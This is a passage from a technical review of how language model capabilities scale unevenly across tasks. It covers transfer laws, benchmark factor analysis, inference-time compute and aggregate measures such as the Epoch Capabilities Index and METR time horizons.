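Later work used a different formula. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), the loss after fine-tuning is

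L = (G + A·p^−α)·f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. Without pretraining, p is 1 and the bracket equals G + A. Setting the two losses equal shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

[(G + A)/(G + A·p^−α)]^(1/β)

This factor doesn't depend on f, and it can't exceed (1 + A/G)^(1/β) however long pretraining lasts. In Hernandez's formula, the multiplier shrinks by a factor of about 6.6 for every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. Someone deciding whether to pay for more task data would reach very different conclusions from the two formulas. A shrinking multiplier better fits Isik's translation results, in which pretraining stopped helping once there was enough translated text. But those results aren't conclusive, because a constant multiplier would also add little once BLEU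 had almost levelled off.

### A few abilities behind many benchmarks

All of these methods require training new models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language understanding.

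They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third emphasised mostly programming.

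Ruan and colleagues treat the components S₁, S₂ and S₃ as measures of ability. Within a family, each rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ·log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The step from ability to a new task's accuracy Y is the same for every family:

log(Y/(1 − Y)) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b

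This separation lets a forecaster combine models with very different recipes. It also gives a curve many more points than a typical model family provides, since most have only three to five sizes.

In the main test, Ruan's group took four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For each task, they fitted the second equation to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much better than those from training compute, and often located the rise in accuracy even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. For the arithmetic tasks, they left GSM8K out of the inputs because it already contains arithmetic and would have made the forecast too easy.

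They also used models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict how well it would do on tasks that require a series of actions, such as operating software. Programming ability had a large weight in both forecasts. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked some of them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions for emergent tasks held up well.

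However, these tests don't forecast how an untrained model will perform, because predicting GPT-4's score as an agent requires its scores on ordinary benchmarks. For an untrained model, the forecaster must first extrapolate its abilities from compute, using θ and ν for its model family. *Sloth* (2024) addresses this by estimating a few underlying skills from a model's parameter count and training tokens, pooling information across families and benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the same idea.

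Other researchers use item response theory, which was developed for exams. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the problem that the constants of an ordinary scaling law apply to only one benchmark. It models the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ here is the language model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If one θ applied to every benchmark, a model's ability measured on one would predict its score on the rest. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) tested this with 102 models and six benchmarks, and found that using a single ability for all six worked worse than using a separate ability for each.

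### One factor or several?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common component g. Language models show this pattern more strongly. A single component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

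The share depends on which models and benchmarks are included. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for long reasoning. The 64% figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence at most. The ADELE technical blog notes that studies also disagree on the number of factors, since one from 2023 found three and another found one.

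Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of the data behind its capability index, found that the first component explained about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch filled the many gaps in the dataset using similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

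Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or models may have many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the abilities are separate, a general index will be of little use for predicting performance on a task that no developer has worked on. Epoch counts Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

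### Shared ability or shared recipes?

Benchmark scores can correlate across released models for reasons other than a shared ability. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text and know which benchmarks customers will look at. Newer models also tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 on almost any test.

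Experiments with a fixed training recipe address part of this objection. In the Apple runs, only scale changed, and scores improved on all twelve tasks. Scores can therefore rise together without newer methods or tuning for benchmarks. But this doesn't establish a shared ability. If twelve unrelated skills all improved with compute, larger models would be better at all of them, and one component would still explain most of the variance.

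Changing the training data is a better test of whether a single ability serves every task. The Apple models trained only on web pages improved on other tasks but not on mathematics or code. A single ability should have brought at least a little progress there too. Their mathematics might have started to improve with more compute, but within the range tested, the correlation between tasks clearly depended on the training text.

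Training data can also explain differences between model families. Many developers now add text that resembles benchmark questions to pretraining, without including the questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) argue that this can make one family look better than another. They corrected for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. A chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that older and newer models then follow the same scaling law on MMLU, and that accuracy starts to rise at a much smaller scale. Some apparent differences in how efficiently families turn compute into ability are therefore differences in preparation for the test.

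### When do rankings agree?

A developer choosing between two models may need to know only which is better, but the order on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

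Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model in the same way on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs, and the link between perplexity and task performance became stronger. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect for two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, using reinforcement learning that doesn't need training questions. Much of the disagreement between rankings therefore comes from how familiar each model is with the type of question. The ranking before fine-tuning is still the relevant one for someone who will use a model without fine-tuning it.

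The strongest models may have no reliable ranking to carry over. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimated several abilities from the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and calculated how uncertain each model's rank was. For every ability, each of the five models with the highest estimates could plausibly have ranked first, and many could also have ranked dozens or hundreds of places lower.

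## Does extra compute at inference help some tasks more than others?

Most of the curves so far compare models that differ in training compute, but a user can also use more compute on each answer from a single model. This extra inference compute helps most when the model can work through a problem in written steps, or when an external check can identify correct answers. It helps least when the model lacks a fact or misreads a picture.

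*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) sorts methods for using extra compute at inference into four groups. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produce many separate answers, revise one answer over several turns, or search a tree of partial solutions by extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. Long reasoning requires a problem that breaks down into steps, and revision requires some sign of what went wrong. Sampling requires a way to choose the best answer, and tree search requires a way to judge partial solutions. None of these methods helps a model give the date of an obscure battle if it never learned it, because the date can't be derived and extra samples would only be more guesses.

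### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Extra attempts pay off at very different points on an easy problem and a hard one:

| Attempts | Easy problem, p = 0.2 | Hard problem, p = 0.001 | Impossible problem, p = 0 |
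|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0% |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. They measured coverage (average pass@k), the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, the coverage of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of the gain on MATH is probably luck, since only the final answer counts and 10,000 guesses will often include the correct one if it is a small whole number.

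None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, which looks like the case in the last column of the table. Brown's group suspects that the models had seen too little code in training.

Across a whole benchmark, coverage c often followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−log c ≈ a·k^−b

This is odd, because on any one problem the chance of failure falls exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the explanation in how difficulty is spread across the benchmark. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the average chance of failure is

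∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^−b

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. When coverage is near 100%, −log c is almost equal to the share of failures, so it follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law can appear only if the problems are distributed in this way near zero.

The exponent b therefore describes how many nearly impossible problems a benchmark contains for a given model. If b is 1, as it is when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ten times as many attempts remove 90% of the remaining failures. If b is 0.3, they remove only half. There is no reason to expect an exponent fitted to one benchmark to hold on another. If some problems are truly impossible for the model, the power law must eventually fail, because coverage levels off below 100%.

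Because the power law comes from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, a forecaster can estimate that distribution and calculate the power law from it. This takes less compute than fitting a line to coverage at several values of k. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer's group found that this method reduced the relative error about tenfold. They also checked the explanation against Pythia's answers to 128 MATH problems, where the distribution had the shape needed to produce a power law.

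### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Under the coverage metric, a problem is solved if any sample is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct one. A computer can do this in three of the five tasks that Brown and colleagues studied. Proof checkers verify formal mathematics, and test programs check competitive programming and SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software. Allowing 250 attempts per repair raised the share that the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed from 15.9% to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

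GSM8K and MATH have no such checker, because the problems are in ordinary language and a user doesn't have the answer key. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the MATH coverage of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers then tried to choose one answer per problem by majority vote, by a reward model (a network trained to score answers), or by a vote weighted with its scores. The biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so the curve is almost flat without the answer key. Majority voting fails on a problem that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts, because the correct answer is outvoted.

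Automatic checkers make mistakes too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same repair. In CodeContests, 122 problems came with Python solutions, and for 35 of them the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that a faulty program will pass a weak test, so some of the measured gain from sampling may not be real.

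### Why more search can spoil a translation

Translation has no proof checker, and its traditional search method, beam search, relies on the model's own probabilities. It builds several candidate translations token by token, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and picks the one with the highest total probability. A wider beam keeps more candidates, which takes more compute and finds translations with higher probability, but the most probable translation isn't always a good one.

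Wider search can make translations worse because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the translation gets longer. Suppose a good translation has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total probability is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. If the model gives a 4% chance to stopping before it has written anything, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. A narrow search follows the 0.7 token at the first step and drops the option of stopping. A wide search keeps that option and selects it at the end. Milder cases of this effect produce translations that leave out part of the sentence.

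Widening the beam can lower BLEU because it can lead to shorter outputs, which BLEU penalises. Developers can correct for length when they compare candidates, but the best correction and beam width may differ between models. So it matters that Ghorbani's group kept their baseline's search settings as they scaled up their translation models.

A learned metric such as COMET could choose among sampled translations instead. But picking the highest-scoring of a thousand samples would risk choosing one that the metric scores too highly. Training on a learned metric seems to have rewarded this kind of error in TranslateGemma.

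### Where written reasoning helps

Writing out steps before the answer, known as chain of thought, helps mainly with calculation and formal logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had tested models with and without chain of thought. On average, it added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols by rule, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Even that small gain may overstate the benefit of chain of thought, since the direct answers used less compute. Combining several direct answers, using the same total compute, might have done as well.

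Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Chain of thought raised GSM8K scores by as much as 66.9 points, but improved scores little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague's group then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn each GSM8K problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. A model that answered straight from the plan got little of the usual benefit of writing out steps. Working through the plan step by step recovered most of that benefit, and running the program in a Python interpreter was usually better still. Written steps seem to help by storing intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 24 without them, a model has to do all the arithmetic before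 it writes the first digit. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add the two results. Many common-sense questions have no intermediate results to store.

Those models reasoned because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default, and users can now adjust that length. In an early example, *s1* (2025) reports 57% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, at 7,320 tokens of reasoning. With every method the paper tested, accuracy eventually levelled off or the model could no longer extend its reasoning.

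Newer models still gain far more on some tasks than on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts at a group right, four on each variant. This is a severe test, since a model that is right on 99% of attempts would pass only about 85% of the groups.

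Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high lifted this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Average reasoning over the whole test rose from 29 tokens to 6,616. At low effort, the model was more reliable on pictures than on the mathematical and rule-following tasks, so which kind of task it handles more reliably depends on the inference budget.

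About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting keys on a ring or following an arrow to the wrong place. If a model misreads the picture, further reasoning may build on the mistake. People were most accurate on the visual questions, so a task's difficulty for humans doesn't explain how little the extra reasoning helped. The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

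The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score rose from 74.3% to 92.4% as its average reasoning grew from 14 tokens to 204. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% with 787 tokens at low effort and 85.8% with 9,852 tokens at its highest setting, a difference well within the noise. Much of the gain can come from the first few hundred tokens, so a comparison that starts above that point will not show it.

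### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* looks for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to around 80%. The written reasoning often included the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant material.

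The study tested reasoning length in two ways. The researchers either asked for more or less reasoning, or drew five answers to each question without mentioning length and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the second test, but not in the first. R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case the extra length didn't cause the errors. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both tests, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

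Other models and tasks behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability version, and its accuracy on the Python version rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning. In a third task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to give weight to irrelevant features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, showed no harm from longer reasoning. Tasks from the earlier inverse-scaling contest, on which larger models did worse, showed very little harm from it, so the two kinds of failure evidently have different causes.

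### Scores over token budgets

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results, and can use millions of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how agents' scores change with the token budget. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual and allowed up to 999 answers per run. When a run grew too long for the model's context, the model replaced earlier steps with a summary.

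The table compares scores at the usual budget, or the top of its range, with scores at the largest budget tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the tasks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
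| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because the budget hardly grew, and its scores were still rising at the end. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed with 625 times as many tokens. Medical answers may depend mostly on what the model already knows, though McFadyen and colleagues also mention the automatic grader and the way they ran the models as possible causes. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varies a lot between models.

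The gain from extra compute depends as much on the starting token budget as on the benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro looks flat in the table only because its usual budget is already past most of that rise.

These curves can't fall, because a run counts as solved from its first correct submission, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then made them worse. Scores didn't change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had found it.

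The gain from extra compute also depends on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. In ordinary use, tests can provide this feedback for programming tasks, but someone asking an expert question usually can't, because they don't know the answer.

McFadyen's group also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting began to help at around 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, presumably because a software agent has to read code and run tests before it can make progress. On FrontierMath, three of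 the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks in one set were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI links this to how long the tasks take people. Across 78 cybersecurity and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed grew as a power law in the time a skilled human would take, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. According to the summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Those examples can only be rough, because under that power law an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many.

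If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget runs out on the longest ones first. The newest models AISI tested had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of it.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

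A weaker model with many attempts can match a stronger model with one. The exchange rate between training and inference compute is how much of one replaces a given amount of the other at the same score. This rate is easier to estimate because Brown and colleagues found that, for models in one family on one task, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts have nearly the same shape but start at different points. If a small model needs 20 attempts to match a larger model's single attempt, it also needs about 20 times as many attempts as the larger model to reach other scores.

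The number of attempts a smaller model needs to match one attempt by a larger model differs by task. When Brown's group gave two Llama 3 models the same inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better. Each token from the larger model takes about nine times as much compute, so the smaller model needed fewer than roughly nine attempts to match each attempt by the larger one in mathematics, and usually more than nine in competitive programming. The mathematics result again assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer.

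The best choice also depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a developer can use Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, or train a larger model with ten times the compute, splitting the increase evenly between parameters and data. The larger model would have about 221 billion parameters and take 5.3 × 10^24 more FLOP to train than Chinchilla did. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, each attempt uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP with Chinchilla and 4.4 × 10^14 with the larger model.

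On a task where Chinchilla needs 20 attempts to match one by the larger model, Chinchilla uses an extra 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per question, and the larger model saves enough inference compute to offset its extra training compute after about 2.2 billion questions. If Chinchilla needs 100 attempts, that number falls to about 390 million. If it needs only three, the larger model never offsets its extra training compute. And if the task requires a fact that only the larger model has learned, no number of attempts will be enough, so extra inference compute can't replace the extra training compute.

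Inference compute doesn't always substitute for training compute. Krajewski's group found that repeated samples on HumanEval helped more as training compute grew. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained less from splitting a budget into separate attempts, but usually scored higher with a large budget. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that inference compute still has no universal scaling law, partly because the results depend on how hard the questions are and how accurate the feedback is.

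*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also reports that small models can sometimes beat much larger ones at the same inference compute. Halving a model's size halves the compute needed for each attempt, so a developer who expects to sample many times has a reason to train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes this case by choosing the training budget and the number of samples together. The argument is weaker for factual questions, since knowledge tasks favour larger models, as Roberts's group found.

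## What does variation between tasks do to forecasts made from aggregate measures?

An aggregate measure is one number that stands for many tasks, such as a benchmark average, a capability index or pretraining loss. Aggregates are usually easier to forecast than single tasks, because better-than-expected results on some tasks partly offset worse-than-expected results on others. But an accurate forecast of the average can still be wrong about most of the tasks, and two models with the same index score or loss can perform very differently on a particular kind of work.

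### Two tasks and their average

Suppose a benchmark consists of two tasks, and a developer tests models at three compute budgets, each ten times the last:

| Relative compute | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 80 | 25 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 40 | 65 |

The average rises by 10 points and then by 12.5, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, but neither task's scores follow a straight line. Task A is levelling off, while task B, a four-option test, stays at chance and then begins to rise. All of the first gain in the average comes from A, and most of the second comes from B.

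Extending the line to the next budget gives an average of about 77, which requires the two scores to add up to about 154. B would need at least 54 even if A reached 100, and 59 if A slowed further and reached 95. B could improve that much, but the average provides no evidence that it will. With A at 95, the average would be 67.5 if B stayed at 40 and 87.5 if B rose to 80. To tell which is more likely, the forecaster needs B's own curve, which so far has only one point above chance.

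*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, a 2024 paper by David Owen of Epoch AI, compared forecasts of overall benchmark scores with forecasts for individual tasks. It used data from eleven model architectures across five orders of magnitude of compute. When Owen extrapolated by a factor of ten in compute, forecasts of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks missed by 18 points, though they still did better than chance. Gadre's group later also found that average performance was easier to predict than performance on individual tasks.

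The size of the improvement is informative. If single-task forecasts typically miss by 18 points and the misses have a correlation of ρ with one another, the miss on an average of k tasks is roughly

18·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With 23 tasks and no correlation, this comes to 3.8 points. It comes to 6 points if ρ is about 0.07. The comparison is loose because Owen's two figures cover different sets of tasks, but it illustrates that even a small correlation can limit the benefit of averaging. With ρ at 0.07, even an average of infinitely many tasks would miss by 4.8 points. Errors could be correlated if, for example, one family of models was better at everything than expected from its compute.

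### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of benchmark scores compares models fairly only if every model takes the same tests. But strong models score near the maximum on old tests, and few people run a 2023 model on the hardest tests of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI based the first version on nearly 40 benchmarks so that the index could track trends for longer than any one benchmark stays useful.

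The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If a model has capability C, its expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 145 should score 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If one model took only the easy test and scored 82%, and another took only the hard test and scored 18%, they would get the same index score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside explainer, notes that any subset of the benchmarks is therefore enough to estimate a model's capability. Estimating the difficulties, however, requires models that took several of the tests.

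The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A 10-point gap near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a 10-point gap near the bottom.

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, and that a benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. If both were exactly true, two models with the same index score would have the same expected score on every benchmark. The index can then be used to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it never took. It can also be used to estimate other measures. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate the length of task that each of two Claude models can handle.

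Forecasting a future model's benchmark score also requires predicting its index score from compute or time. Epoch AI estimates that the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If the best model now scores 160 on the index, its expected score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1 is 27%. If the 14-point trend continues, the best model's expected score in a year is 60%. Epoch's uncertainty for a top model is typically about 3 index points in either direction, which is 7 or 8 percentage points on the benchmark near the middle of this curve. Uncertainty about the trend would add to that.

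The index is much less suited to extrapolating from small models. Epoch AI prioritizes testing the strongest models, so its coverage of small ones has more gaps. The 90% interval for StableLM, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, runs from 33 to 72.

Specialised models also fit the index badly. DeepSeek Coder, a 33-billion-parameter model built for programming, scores 95.6. Mistral 7B, a general model that came out five weeks earlier with about a fifth of the parameters, scores 111.8. Their 90% intervals don't quite overlap, yet DeepSeek Coder is probably the better choice for programming.

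### Tied on the index, far apart at work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index. Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models it tested met the standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

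A gap of 17 points is large for two models that are indistinguishable on the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gap that size would require a difference of about 9 index points under the formula, which is more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. The tasks all come from one organisation, and other employers might find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. Still, the direction fits Epoch's earlier analysis of its benchmark data, in which Claude models stood out on a second component that favoured office work and operating a computer.

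METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, uses another aggregate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best-known figures are for software and research tasks. In 2025 METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, with these results:

| Kind of task | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
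|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

METR warned that the estimate for any one benchmark was noisy, but some of the differences are too large to dismiss. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about 21 to 27 months behind software, so a forecaster could shift the software curve by that amount. That wouldn't work for driving, because the gap would keep widening. Over two years, the software horizon would grow 64-fold and the driving horizon about 2.3-fold.

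### One trend, several developers

A trend in the highest score also combines results from developers whose models improve at different rates. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

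Epoch's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by 5.1 points in the seven months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by 12.5 points in the six and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. The exact rates are unreliable because they come from only four models, each with an uncertainty of a few points. A forecaster might attribute one acceleration in the overall trend to the whole industry, then be surprised by a second when another developer adopts the same methods later.

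Different aggregates can also give different dates and sizes for an acceleration. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the units. In a later comparison, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. The same progress would appear to keep accelerating if it were measured in hours.

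### Pretraining loss is an average too

Pretraining loss averages over tokens instead of tasks, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. Suppose a skill matters on one token in 10,000. A model that raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99% on those tokens has learned the skill almost completely, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. Thousands of skills learned at different times could add up to a smooth fall in the loss, as in Michaud's quanta model.

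A lower loss doesn't guarantee better accuracy, even on the predictions used to calculate it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises to match. Suppose a model answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99% would rank worse on perplexity, with an average loss of 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6.

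Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless makes a strong case for loss as a measure of general progress. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Progress in prediction should therefore be a good indicator of general progress, including in abilities that nobody has thought to test. Loss also has no equivalent of a perfect exam score. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

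### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

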